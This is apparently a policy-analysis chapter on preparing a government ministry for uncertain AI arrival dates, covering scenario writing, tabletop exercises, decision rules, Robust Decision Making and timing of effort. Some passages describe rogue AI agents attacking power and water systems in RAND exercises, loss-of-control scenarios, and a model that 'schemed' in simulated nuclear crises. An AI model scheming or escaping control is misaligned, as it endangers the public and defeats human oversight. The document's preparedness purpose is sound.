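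The kind of future a story describes can be much more likely than the story itself. If twenty different stories all end with advanced AI arriving before 2033, and each has a 2% chance, the chance of an early arrival is 40%.

People often find a detailed story more convincing than a bare claim. Rating two things together as more likely than one of them alone is called the conjunction fallacy. It is always a mistake, because whenever both things happen, each one happens. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, a bright, outspoken woman who had cared about social justice as a student. Most people thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

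Some of them may have read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist", which would make the answer reasonable. That explanation doesn't fit another of the pair's experiments, in which separate groups of professional forecasters each saw only one question. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations between the United States and the Soviet Union would be broken off. The second group gave higher estimates, presumably because an invasion supplied a reason for the break.

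In a related bias, the simulation heuristic, people tend to rate events as more likely when they can easily imagine them. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that writing out a future in painstaking detail makes it easier to imagine than futures the writer hasn't written. An official who has spent a month on Early acceleration is therefore a poor judge of its probability.

The ministry can guard against both biases by estimating the chance of an early arrival before anyone starts writing. Writers can then mark the steps their conclusion depends on. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance, the probability of all ten happening is 35%, but a conclusion that depends on only three of them needs a sequence with a probability of 73%. It also helps to write the rival scenarios at the same length and to ask someone who had no part in the draft where the story skips a step.

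### How a tabletop exercise works

A lone writer has to imagine what every actor wants, and may not try very hard to defeat their own plan. In a tabletop exercise, other people take over those decisions. Designs vary, but a full role-play for the ministry could run like this:

1. **Roles.** The organiser assigns people to play the minister, the finance ministry, two competing AI developers, an electricity company and an attacker.
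2. **Private aims.** Each player gets a card that the others can't see. One developer's card might explain that its new system has doubled the speed of its research, and that it will run out of money unless it stays ahead of its rival.
3. **Moves.** The organiser describes the opening events. Each player decides what to do over the next three months, and can bargain with the others or act in secret.
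4. **Referee.** A referee works out the consequences, perhaps using dice where the result is uncertain, and describes the new situation. The next turn then begins.
5. **Debrief.** The players reveal their aims and go back over the decisions that mattered. A notetaker lists the information, powers and resources that people wanted and didn't have.

The AI Futures Project values its tabletop exercise because players pursue the aims of their roles, which brings the resulting stories closer to equilibrium. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 such exercises.

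### Intelligence Rising

The longest-running AI example is Intelligence Rising, which a group of researchers began as a free-form exercise in 2018 and gave stricter rules in 2019. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to build radically transformative AI. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) draws lessons from the first 30 events. It recommends role-play for finding critical decision points and gaps in research, and for promoting shared visions of beneficial AI. That last use is legitimate, but it is somewhat at odds with using the same game as evidence.

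The facilitators later reviewed 43 games they had run between September 2020 and July 2024. Races between the teams tended to make the games unstable. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game. Someone outside the team conducted structured interviews with the three lead facilitators, which is better than relying on informal recollection. Still, the findings rest mainly on the judgement of people who had spent years running the game.

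### RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

RAND's exercises are shorter and simpler. They last two hours and usually have 10 to 16 players, who need no preparation. They are set 12 to 18 months ahead, in a world otherwise much like today's. In the standard version, players act as members of the US National Security Council, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. An expert briefs them on a crisis, and they discuss what to recommend to the president. In the second turn the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and at the end the facilitator asks them to reassess their first decisions.

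*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. The scenario opens with a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and power and water systems that kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

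Players' recommendations depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they considered it an act of war and wanted to move forces to deter further action around Taiwan. If a rogue AI had attacked, they needed China's rapid help to lock down networks. The government could hardly do both, so players in every run wanted faster ways to trace an attack. They also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Every group wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted that the government could.

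In another report of the same series, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe six runs of Two Moonshots. In the scenario, China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then claims to have AGI already and asks for government support. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Those who worried more about safety would have given up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. The players had the same briefing, so their differences must have come largely from the beliefs and values they already held.

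By the autumn of 2025, according to RAND's Rich Girven, his team had run 52 exercises using nine scenarios. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the number in the hundreds. The newest results include:

- **Economic disruption.** RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on economic and societal impacts (2026) covers 26 games played up to May 2026. In nearly all of them, players warned that AGI could displace workers faster than retraining and unemployment systems could respond. The report recommends emergency spending powers that a government approves in advance and can use once job losses pass a set level.
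- **Foreign exploitation of unrest.** For RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on "societal warfare" (2026), players faced a Chinese influence campaign that fed on anger about AI and led to attacks on data centres and similar targets. In seven games, they struggled to decide quickly enough who was responsible and how to respond.
- **Loss of control.** RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on this subject (2026) also draws on 26 games, played up to February. One of its five scenarios, Business and Civil Society, appears in the economic report too, so RAND may have counted some games in both.

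The Canadian think tank CIGI held a similar full-day exercise with the government's Privy Council Office in spring 2025, and CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* describes the findings as preliminary. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* (2026), relaying reporting by Axios, says leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories are also working through cases in which a rogue AI damages banks, telecommunications or utilities, including how to educate Congress afterwards.

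In the standard version of RAND's exercise, all the players are on the same side. Nobody plays China or the AI company with aims of their own, as they would in a full role-play. The exercises are therefore useful for finding out what officials would want to know and have, but are much weaker evidence of how an opponent would respond.

### Why many games are not a sample of futures

RAND scripted a rogue AI attack on the United States into all four runs of Robot Insurgency, so the runs don't show that such an attack is certain. It is easier to mistake a built-in outcome for evidence about the real world when players seem to choose it. Races are common in Intelligence Rising, but every team is told to pursue transformative AI, so the game can't show how often real governments would choose to race. Referees' beliefs also affect the results, since a referee who expects treaties to fail will probably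 let them fail in the game.

Players also resemble one another. RAND invited people who worked in offices dealing with AI or national security, had shown an interest in AI, or were recommended by its own AI experts or other guests. Analysts filled 33 of the 50 places in the Robot Insurgency runs, and current or former government officials filled the other 17. If nearly everyone in that circle overestimates how quickly AI spreads through the economy, another game with the same kind of people won't correct the error.

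A standard formula shows how little repetition helps in that case. If n games have an average correlation of ρ (rho) with one another, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent games. With 43 games and an invented correlation of 0.3, that is 43/13.6, or about three. A thousand more games would barely help, since the result can never exceed 1/0.3, or 3.3. Even those three would be a sample of how such people play such a game, and not of what will happen in the world.

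Language models can play thousands of games cheaply, but their own tendencies affect how they play. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) placed different models in simulated nuclear crises. Claude managed escalation much as a sophisticated human would, GPT was prone to wishful thinking, and Gemini schemed. An organiser who used only one model might easily mistake its tendencies for features of nuclear crises.

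Games are better for finding ways a plan can fail, because one plausible failure is enough to justify a closer look. Repeating a game is most useful when the organiser changes something between runs, such as the referee, the players' professions or the speed of AI progress. A result that still appears after all three have changed is less likely to depend on any one of them.

### The Staged plan in an early acceleration

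Here is one page of Early acceleration, with invented details, for a ministry that chose Staged and so has a small team and 30 units in reserve:

| Date | Events | The ministry |
|---|---|---|
| January 2028 | AI is already speeding up AI research | Its team of 12 is ready and tests released systems |
| October 2028 | The leading developer keeps its best system for its own research | Asks to test the system, and the developer refuses |
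| 12 February 2029 | An AI agent disables the payroll of several hospitals | All 12 stop testing to investigate, but can't tell whether a criminal, a state or nobody directed it |
| 5 March 2029 | A similar agent gets into a water company | Asks to spend the reserve, and the finance ministry wants a full business case |
| 14 May 2029 | Banks and foreign governments are hiring every specialist they can find | Receives the 30 units and advertises 20 posts |
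| June 2029 | The developer's internal system becomes capable of causing an incident too large to contain | Doesn't know |
| 16 July 2029 | AI agents shut down much of the electricity network | Has the same 12 people, most of the reserve unspent, and no power to order companies to disconnect |

The team and the reserve were both ready as planned, but neither helped much. The plan assumed that the ministry could spend the reserve within weeks, but nobody had asked the finance ministry whether it would agree. The ten-week wait was only part of the problem, because even if the money had been available on 5 March, the ministry would have been recruiting at the same time as everyone else, and its first new staff would probably have arrived after July.

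Both problems have fairly cheap solutions if the ministry starts early. The finance ministry can approve the conditions for releasing the reserve in 2027. The ministry can also pay universities and security firms one unit a year, from 2028 to 2036, to keep 20 specialists available at two weeks' notice. That takes nine units from the reserve and leaves 21. If the scenario then plays out as before, the specialists arrive on 26 February, 20 weeks before the large incident, and the original team can go back to testing.

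Access to the developer's internal system is harder to arrange. If a law takes two years to pass, the ministry has to start on it in January 2027 to have it in force when the first hospital is hit. If the developer is abroad, the law may not apply to it, and the ministry would need an agreement with that country's government. Staged includes neither the law nor the agreement. It also doesn't settle who may order a utility to disconnect, or which steps to take before anyone knows who is responsible.

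None of these gaps depends on the attack starting with hospital payrolls. A planner can confirm that by replacing the hospitals with a port or a bank and playing the scenario through again. But the story can't establish that 20 extra specialists would prevent the July incident, or even that they would come when called. The ministry can easily test whether they would come by calling them out without warning in 2028 and counting how many turn up.

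## Choosing actions that hold up across scenarios

The next step is to score each of the minister's three options in each of the three scenarios. The scores here are invented and run from 0, if the ministry's spending achieves nothing, to 100, if the ministry contains every incident up to 2036 and is ready for whatever comes afterwards.

| | Early acceleration | Steady rise | Plateau | Worst case |
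|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 80 | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Slow | 10 | 70 | 80 | 10 |
| Staged | 60 | 65 | 60 | 60 |

Slow scores badly only in Early acceleration, where its institution comes too late. Fast is ready in time for that scenario and for the first small incidents of Steady rise, but its money runs out long before a plateau ends. The score of 60 for Staged in Early acceleration is based on the assumption that the ministry has closed the gaps it found when it played the scenario through.

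An option's regret in a scenario is the gap between its score and the best score in that scenario. Fast has the best score in Early acceleration, at 80, and Slow has the best scores in the other two scenarios, at 70 and 80.

| | Early acceleration | Steady rise | Plateau | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0 | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Slow | 70 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Staged | 20 | 5 | 20 | 20 |

Staged is the most robust of the three options. It has by far the best worst case and never falls more than 20 points behind the best option, though it does not come first in any of the three scenarios.

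### How likely an early arrival has to be

Let p be the probability of Early acceleration, and split the rest equally between the other two scenarios. Fast averages 35 over those two, Slow 75 and Staged 62.5, so the expected values are:

- **Fast:** 80p + 35(1 − p) = 35 + 45p
- **Slow:** 10p + 75(1 − p) = 75 − 65p
- **Staged:** 60p + 62.5(1 − p) = 62.5 − 2.5p

Slow has the highest expected value when p is below 0.20, Staged when p is between 0.20 and about 0.58, and Fast when p is higher. The first threshold is where Slow and Staged have equal expected value (12.5 = 62.5p), and the second is where Staged and Fast do (27.5 = 47.5p).

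The minister only needs to know which of these ranges p lies in. A year of research that moved the estimate from 30% to 50% wouldn't change the decision, even if the new estimate were more accurate. At p = 0.30, a minister who knew which scenario was coming could always choose the best option and expect 76.5 points, about 15 more than Staged offers, but no available forecast provides that certainty.

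People who disagree about p can still agree on Staged. Suppose one adviser puts p at 15% and another at 63%, a gap roughly as wide as the one between the expert panel and Kokotajlo over AGI before 2033. The first adviser prefers Slow, and expects Staged to be only 3.1 points worse but Fast to be 23.5 points worse. The second prefers Fast, and expects Staged to be only 2.4 points worse but Slow to be about 29 points worse.

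### When the scores or the scenarios are wrong

The thresholds depend on splitting the remaining probability equally. Staged is best from 9% to 43% if all of the remainder goes to Steady rise, and from 29% to 67% if all of it goes to Plateau. Staged is therefore best between 29% and 43% however the minister divides the rest.

A wrong score can matter more than a wrong probability. The 60 for Staged in Early acceleration is the most doubtful number in the table, because it depends on repairs to the plan. If the ministry never makes them and the true score is 30, Staged doesn't have the highest expected value at any p. Slow is best when p is below about 36%, and Fast is best above that. Staged needs a score of about 32 or more in Early acceleration to have the highest expected value at any p. With a score of 30, it would still have the best worst case (30) and the smallest maximum regret (50),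 so the decision would depend on which rule the minister used.

The three scenarios also leave out an arrival in 2031, which suits neither Fast nor Slow. The scores there might be 25 for Fast, 20 for Slow and 45 for Staged, which can use its reserve to renew its small team. With only the three scenarios, a minister who gives Early acceleration 15% should choose Slow over Staged, by 65.3 points to 62.1. If the same minister moves 10 percentage points from the two later scenarios to an arrival in 2031, the choice changes narrowly to Staged, by 60.4 to 59.8.

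A missing scenario could also hurt Staged. For example, several large incidents might happen at once in 2035 and overwhelm its smaller institution. If Slow scores 75 in that scenario, Staged 25 and Fast 10, the largest regret for Staged rises from 20 to 50. That is still below 65 for Fast and 70 for Slow, but no longer by a comfortable margin. The ministry can't identify every missing scenario, but it can ask what would have to happen for Staged to be the worst choice, and add any plausible answer to the set.

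### Four decision rules

Expected value is one of several rules for choosing from such a table. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed maximin, which compares options only by their worst cases. Leonard Savage, another statistician, proposed minimizing the largest regret. The economist Herbert Simon called the search for a good-enough option satisficing.

| Rule | Choose the option with | Ministry's choice | Standard objection |
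|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | The highest average, weighted by probability | Depends on p | It needs probabilities that nobody can defend or agree on |
| Maximin | The best worst case | Staged | It ignores everything except the worst case |
| Minimax regret | The smallest largest regret | Staged | An option that nobody chooses can change the ranking of the others |
| Satisficing | An acceptable score in every scenario, or in as many as possible | Staged, if 50 is acceptable | The acceptable score is arbitrary |

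The objection to maximin applies as soon as someone adds an extreme scenario. Suppose advanced AI arrives in late 2027, and Fast scores 12, Staged 10 and Slow 5. Fast beats Staged because it has more half-trained recruits. These scores are now the worst cases for all three options, so the maximin choice switches to Fast because of a two-point difference in a future where every option fails. The 40 points that Fast gives up in Plateau don't affect the choice.

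Minimax regret is less sensitive to hopeless scenarios because an option's regret is small wherever nothing else does much better. Its weakness is that adding an option can change which of the existing ones it chooses, even when the new option is rejected. Suppose Staged is unavailable. Fast's largest regret is 60 and Slow's is 70, so the minister chooses Fast. Now add a grander institution that scores 0 in Early acceleration, 60 in Steady rise and 100 in Plateau. Fast's largest regret rises to 80, in Plateau, and the grander institution's is also 80, in Early acceleration. Slow's stays at 70, so the minister switches to Slow.

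With satisficing, if the minimum score is 50, only Staged is acceptable in all three scenarios. If the minister insists on 66, Staged is acceptable in none of them, Fast in one and Slow in two. The rule works better when the minimum comes from outside the exercise, for example from a legal duty or from a level of damage that the electricity network could survive.

Defenders of expected value can reasonably reply that a minister who chooses Staged is acting as if p were between 20% and 58%, whatever reason the minister gives. But that range is wide enough that many people who could never agree on a single number would accept it.

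### Robust Decision Making

Three options in three scenarios fit on a sheet of paper. Robust Decision Making (RDM), which Lempert, Popper and Bankes developed at RAND, uses a computer to test a plan against far more futures. The aim, according to Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, is to make better decisions rather than better predictions. An analysis goes through five steps:

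1. **Propose a plan.** The parties also agree on what would count as failure, which factors are uncertain, and a model that connects the two.
2. **Simulate it.** The computer runs the plan through hundreds or thousands of combinations of the uncertain factors.
3. **Find out when it fails.** A statistical search looks for the conditions that the failures have in common.
4. **Amend it.** The planners add actions that deal with those conditions.
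5. **Compare.** They run the old and new plans through the same futures, look at the trade-offs, and go round again if necessary.

The third step, scenario discovery, is to describe the conditions under which the plan failed and use those descriptions as the scenarios. Planners using a grid or morphological analysis instead write their scenarios before testing the plan. *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios* (Groves and Lempert, 2007) applied an early version of scenario discovery to water management in California.

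Suppose the ministry simulated Staged in 1,000 futures and it failed in 240. A common search method, the patient rule induction method (PRIM), starts with all 1,000 and repeatedly removes a small group of futures at one end of one factor's range, each time picking the group whose removal leaves the highest proportion of failures. It might end with "arrival before mid-2030 and a warning of less than six months", which describes 200 futures, 160 of them failures. Analysts judge this description by its coverage and density. Coverage is the share of all failures that it includes, here 160/240, or 67%. Density is the share of its futures that are failures, here 160/200, or 80%. A narrower description would usually have higher density but lower coverage, so someone has to choose how to balance the two.

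RAND's *Metropolitan Water District of Southern California Case Study* describes a real example, a test of the district's 2015 plan that was completed in early 2020. The district is a wholesaler that supplies 26 water agencies, which together serve about 19 million customers. The analysts combined 101 climate futures with four projections of population and water use, three assumptions about groundwater, two about pumping rules in the Sacramento–San Joaquin delta, and two about whether a large project there, the WaterFix, would go ahead, for a total of 4,848 futures. The plan failed in a future if shortages above 10,000 acre-feet (about 12 million cubic metres) would occur more than 10% of the time in some year before 2035.

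The analysts looked first at the 2,424 futures in which the WaterFix went ahead. The plan failed in 565 of them, or 23%, and PRIM helped the team reduce those failures to three scenarios:

- **High growth.** The plan failed in 58% of these futures, and survived mainly where rainfall increased in all the regions that supply the water.
- **Moderate growth with a warmer, slightly drier climate.** The plan failed in 65% of the futures where local rainfall fell by more than 1.7% and temperatures rose by about 2.5°F (1.4°C) or more, unless the other regions became much wetter.
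- **Low growth with severe drying.** Here the trouble came when local rainfall fell by more than 22% and rainfall in the northern Californian source region by more than about 12%.

The second scenario is the most useful because few people would have guessed that such a small decline in rainfall would matter so much under fairly ordinary growth. Planners can also watch for it, since rainfall and temperature are easy to measure.

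The 23% is the share of simulated futures in which the plan fails, not the probability that it will fail, so it depends on which futures the analysts chose to simulate. High growth was one of four population projections and made up a quarter of the cases, but it accounts for roughly 350 of the 565 failures. Without that projection, the failure rate would have been about 12%.

RAND also found that the plan failed far more often without the WaterFix. The state has since withdrawn its permit application for the project, so the analysis without it may prove more relevant, though it was less detailed. The study stopped after the third step. It suggested what to monitor but did not design an amended plan or compare one with the original. Planners for the Colorado River went further in a study finished in 2012, which tested four packages of new measures in 23,508 futures. The two packages that best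 protected the water level in Lake Mead could cost up to $7.5 billion a year, and in many of the driest futures none of the four was enough.

RDM is harder to apply to AI because it needs a model of how a plan performs under given conditions. The Californian wholesaler already had one for its water system, but nobody has a comparable model of how a government would cope with an AI crisis. Running an unreliable model thousands of times doesn't make its results reliable. The ministry could still build a rough version in a spreadsheet, drawing arrival dates, warning times and hiring delays at random. This would mainly be useful for finding which combinations of delays make the plan fail, since the proportion of runs that fail would mean very little.

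### A pilot for AI crises

One attempt to apply the principles of RDM to AI uses human judgement instead of a simulation. In August 2026, a team from a governance programme run by Arcadia Impact tried out a method from defence, in which planners ask what a state must be able to do across many possible crises without first deciding which is most likely. Their paper, *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026), cites Britain's experience with pandemics as a reason for this approach. Influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the preparations didn't anticipate a disease that people without symptoms could spread.

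The team chose four classes of threat and varied three yes-or-no factors in each.

| Threat class | What varies between scenarios |
|---|---|
| Loss of control of AI | Whether access is concentrated, whether the harm is tangible, whether AI has begun improving itself |
| Concentration of power | Whether anyone intends the outcome, whether the actor is authorised, whether AI acts without human approval |
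| AI and biology | Whether anyone intends the outcome, whether the actor is authorised, whether access is concentrated |
| AI and cyberattacks | Whether anyone intends the outcome, whether access is concentrated, whether AI acts without human approval |

Three factors give eight combinations per class, or 32 in all, but the finished library has 28 scenarios by one count in the paper and 29 by another. When several published scenarios fitted the same combination, the team chose the most severe.

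A capability in this method is something a government can do to a particular target, such as containing an AI system after a company has deployed it. The team listed 65. For each capability in each scenario, a rater first answers three yes-or-no questions, which the paper calls gates:

- **Applicable:** does the scenario create a need for it?
- **Deployable:** could a competent government improvise it in time, without having prepared?
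- **Necessary:** would the response fail without it, because nothing could replace it?

The rater then scores the capability's effectiveness as negligible, partial or major, and its side effects as low, significant or severe. A government turns these ratings into priorities by choosing a decision rule and calculating the share of scenarios in which each capability satisfies it.

| Decision rule | A capability counts in a scenario if it is |
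|---|---|
| No-regret | Applicable and at least partly effective, without severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | Able to change the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do-no-harm | At least partly effective, at no cost beyond money and effort |
| Load-bearing | At least partly effective and impossible to replace |
| Worst-case | Load-bearing in a scenario that threatens human existence |

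"No-regret" has a looser meaning here than in the ministry's table, because the rule is applied without comparing a capability with the best alternative or accounting for its cost.

The team ran out of time after rating 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under most of the rules. The exception was the decisive-only rule, under which containing deployed AI came first, counting in 32% of scenarios, and mobilising institutions counted in only 4%. A government would generally have had to prepare 12 of the 13 capabilities in advance. The gap between what scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, but only 38% for biology and 36% for cyberattacks, where existing agencies could do part of the work.

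Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if most rules keep giving the same ranking, a government could act before settling how much risk it will accept. They treat the ranking itself as tentative, and the agreement between rules also calls for caution. Four of the five rules require a capability to be at least partly effective, and two of those four are stricter versions of the other two (do-no-harm of no-regret, and worst-case of load-bearing). A capability that raters find modestly helpful almost everywhere will tend to do well under all four. The only rule that requires a major effect gave a different order. The agreement may therefore come largely from how the team wrote the rules, and rating the other 52 capabilities would not fix that.

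The pilot also found that some loss-of-control scenarios require up to 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, and that the response fails if any required capability is missing. If that is right, ranking capabilities one at a time is misleading for those scenarios, because a government that bought only the top six would gain almost nothing. It would need to buy all the required capabilities or find a way to make some of them less essential.

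A pilot this small can still show that the procedure works in practice and how much labour it takes. A complete table for 28 scenarios would have 1,820 pairs of capability and scenario, each with up to five ratings, or about 9,100 judgements from every rater. The pilot cannot show which capabilities a country should buy first, because a capability that ranks highest among 13 could be in the middle of a list of 65, and a disagreement between only two raters could reflect either a difficult case or an eccentric opinion. The percentages, like the 23% in California, also depend on the choice of scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that leaving the scenarios unweighted makes the composition of the library an implicit weighting, and their preference for severe cases tilts it towards catastrophe.

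Two of their recommendations take little enough effort that this evidence justifies following them. A government can name a lead institution for each kind of crisis, and check which contacts it already has with AI companies, their suppliers and foreign regulators. Naming a lead institution would have helped the ministry in July 2029, when nobody knew who could order utilities to disconnect.

### Actions that pay on only one timeline

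Sarma and colleagues divide policies into those worth having no matter when transformative AI arrives and those that make sense only on a particular timeline. Their first group includes technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking progress, and forums for international coordination. Their second includes strict near-term safety requirements, which suit an early arrival, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs, which suits a late one.

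The division is useful, but an action can move from one group to the other depending on how long it takes. Slow would build exactly the kind of expertise that appears in the first group, and it still scores 10 in Early acceleration because the expertise arrives in 2033. Sarma and colleagues concede that many of their preparations might not mature in time under the shortest timelines, and advise starting at once with whatever is quick. For the ministry, it is more informative to sort individual actions than whole options:

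| Action | Early acceleration | Steady rise | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the conditions for spending the reserve in 2027 | Saves ten weeks | Useful | Harmless |
| Make developers allow tests before release | Useful if in force by early 2029 | Useful | Some use |
| Hire a team of 12 | Useful | Useful | Some use |
| Spend the other 70 units on a much larger team now | Pays | Mostly wasted by 2034 | Wasted |
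| Spend them on laboratories and permanent posts | Wasted | Pays | Pays if parliament renews the budget |

The first three actions are worth taking at almost any value of p, and the first costs almost nothing. The argument about timelines matters only for the remaining 70 units.

Many people think such arguments should favour early arrival, because being unprepared for advanced AI is worse than preparing too soon. Sarma and colleagues accept this for security policy and advise governments to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. They also report the objections that money spent on speculative dangers is not available for present ones, that badly designed rules can entrench the largest companies, and that nobody can count the inventions a rule prevented. Taken far enough, the asymmetry could also justify almost any precaution.

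The ministry's scores illustrate both sides of that argument. The original scores have little asymmetry, since the largest regret is 70 for preparing too late and 60 for preparing too early. This is partly because the scale stops at 0, so an unprepared ministry cannot do worse than one that spent nothing, however terrible the incident. Suppose the minister lowers Slow's score in Early acceleration to −200 to account for a national blackout. Slow then beats Staged only if p is below about 5%, down from 20%. At −2,000, the threshold falls to 0.6%. For any probability above zero, a large enough negative number will make Staged beat Slow, so the minister should have to say how many days of blackout, or how many deaths, the number represents.

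## Dividing effort between early and late arrival

The ministry can take its low-effort, robust actions whatever it believes about arrival dates, but it still has to divide the remaining 70 units between preparing for an early arrival and preparing for a late one. Planning for the median forecast year can go badly wrong even when the median is correct, because the distributions for AI timelines are so wide.

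### Planning for the median date

*Broad Timelines*, Ord's essay for Forethought, divides Kokotajlo's distribution by American presidential term. The distribution gives a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. A planner who prepared only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being wrong.

Suppose a funder with this distribution has to choose between two projects. A quick one will be ready in January 2029 and is worth 2 points if it finishes before AI arrives. A slow one will be ready in January 2033 and is worth 10 points on the same condition. The slow project has a 37% chance (13% + 24%) of being ready in time, so its expected value is 3.7 points, compared with about 1.4 (0.72 × 2) for the quick one. A funder who looked only at the median, 2030, would reject the slow project as about three years too late. If the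 slow project were worth only 3 points, its expected value would be about 1.1 and the quick one would be better. To choose between them, the funder needs the payoffs and the chances of finishing in time, which the median alone doesn't provide.

The example treats both projects as worthless once AI arrives. But some of the most important decisions about AI may come afterwards, in which case the slow project would be worth more than 3.7.

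### Ord's case for broad timelines

Ord thinks almost everyone should hold a wide distribution, for two reasons. First, well-informed people disagree, so anyone with a narrow range has to assume that equally capable people who disagree with them are probably seeing the matter less clearly. Second, many of those people are very uncertain. When the research group Epoch AI collected leading estimates in 2023, every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide.

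His own distribution, which has a median of 2038, is for the arrival of AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. He chose this threshold because plans that mature after AI reaches it are likely to be disrupted.

Ord expects policymakers to make two mistakes when AI timelines are this uncertain. One is to pick whichever credible date they prefer, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The other is to wait until the experts know more. He argues that by then only the crudest responses will be available.

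Ord wants governments, academics and civil society to hedge more against early arrival, but he suspects that specialists in AI risk already hedge heavily against it, and may even be betting on it. He thinks they should give more thought to late arrival, when the world would be different. By 2035 other companies might lead, China might be ahead in chips, and unemployment might have made strict regulation popular. He therefore advises specialists to stay open to policies that would fail today, and to compromise less with the people now in charge of companies and governments.

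A late arrival also leaves time for slow work, such as founding a research field, training students or finishing a PhD. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book keeps 80% of its value. When someone's best option takes five to ten years, he guesses that it would still be their best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines. For someone who shares Kokotajlo's median of 2030, the same book would lose more than half its value.

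Readers who replied to the essay mostly accepted the wide distribution but disputed what follows from it. One, who gave a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years, thought most people should concentrate on early arrival anyway. They argued that this work is easier to aim, because less will have changed, and that it usually stays useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late arrival is less useful if AI comes early. Another doubted that preparing for early arrival is so harmless, because AI companies use the same expectation of early arrival to justify pushing ahead. A third thought specialists were hedging less than Ord supposed. This reader said that much of the specialists' research concerns problems other than controlling AI's goals and rarely explains how anyone would solve those problems in time if AI came soon, and wanted more work on slowing AI down.

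The threshold also drew an objection, because Ord's examples of transformation could happen years apart. These examples include AI that could take over, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled technological progress. Ord agreed, but replied that with a precise threshold, such as replacing 99% of remote jobs, planners would also have to forecast how the date it is reached relates to the deadline they care about. The ministry avoids some of this trouble because it chose a threshold to fit its own decision.

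### The asymmetry of costs

If being unprepared is worse than preparing too soon, as many people think, early arrival deserves more effort than its probability alone would justify. In the case Sarma and colleagues set out, a country that is unprepared in the early 2030s could face dangerous AI without safeguards, failures in critical systems and confused regulation. If AI instead arrives in 2050, the country has merely bought its testing laboratories, technical staff and monitoring early, and it can use them in the meantime.

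Haste also causes harm beyond the money it diverts. Badly designed rules can hold back open-source developers and prevent people from using today's AI for defence. This harm builds up gradually across many people, often years later, whereas everyone notices a disaster and knows whom to blame. Officials may therefore give the harm from haste too little weight, even when it is large.

Both sides have a point, and much depends on whether the money buys something that lasts. "Early investment" is cheap insurance if it does, but Fast's team does not last.

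Sarma and colleagues would assume an early arrival only in security policy. They think support for research and training should stay steady whatever the latest forecasts, because stopping and restarting is expensive. Labour policy can wait for visible effects on jobs, but only if the government has already built the systems it would need, because improving unemployment insurance and retraining takes years of legislation and administration. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't cover how the ministry should split its money between actions that each help in only some scenarios.

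### When effort does the most good

Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, published twelve years before *Broad Timelines*, that an hour of work on existential risks (those that threaten humanity's survival or long-term potential) can be worth far more in one year than in another. People see distant threats poorly, so specific research done decades ahead may address the wrong danger or duplicate what others would have done anyway. He thought it plausible that such early research was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

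Other kinds of work are more valuable when done early. A change of direction helps more the sooner it comes, and so does training, because people use the skills for longer. Recruiting can compound, and Ord thought one early hour of it might produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research has to go through many stages in order, so extra staff cannot do them all at once. Ord was least sure how much this mattered.

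In 2014 he advised putting more effort into direction, skills and growth over the next decade, and doing more of the specific research after that. In one survey at the time, the experts' median estimate for roughly human-level AI was 2040. That decade has now passed, so his argument supports more specific research now than it did then. A planner who expects AI before 2030 has even less reason to spend years recruiting.

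Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, tried to put numbers on the choice. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compared safety work for AI arriving within 20 years ("soon") with work for AI arriving in the 50 years after that ("later"). He asked colleagues at the institute to estimate four ratios:

| Ratio | Median estimate | Range |
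|---|---|---|
| Probability of soon to probability of later | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work if AI comes soon, compared with later | 1.5 | 0.5–3 |
| Total work the later problem will receive, compared with the soon problem | 10 | 1.4–30 |
| Work already done on the later problem, compared with the soon problem | 3 | 1–10 |

His first model assumes that today's work does not affect how much others do. An extra unit of work on the early case is then worth about three times as much as a unit on the later case (0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3). Early arrival is much less likely, but extra work on it is worth more because few people will have had time to contribute. His second model assumes that work attracts more work, so that 1% more today means 1% more permanently. The ratio falls to 0.66 (0.22 × 3), so work on the later case is worth about one and a half times as much.

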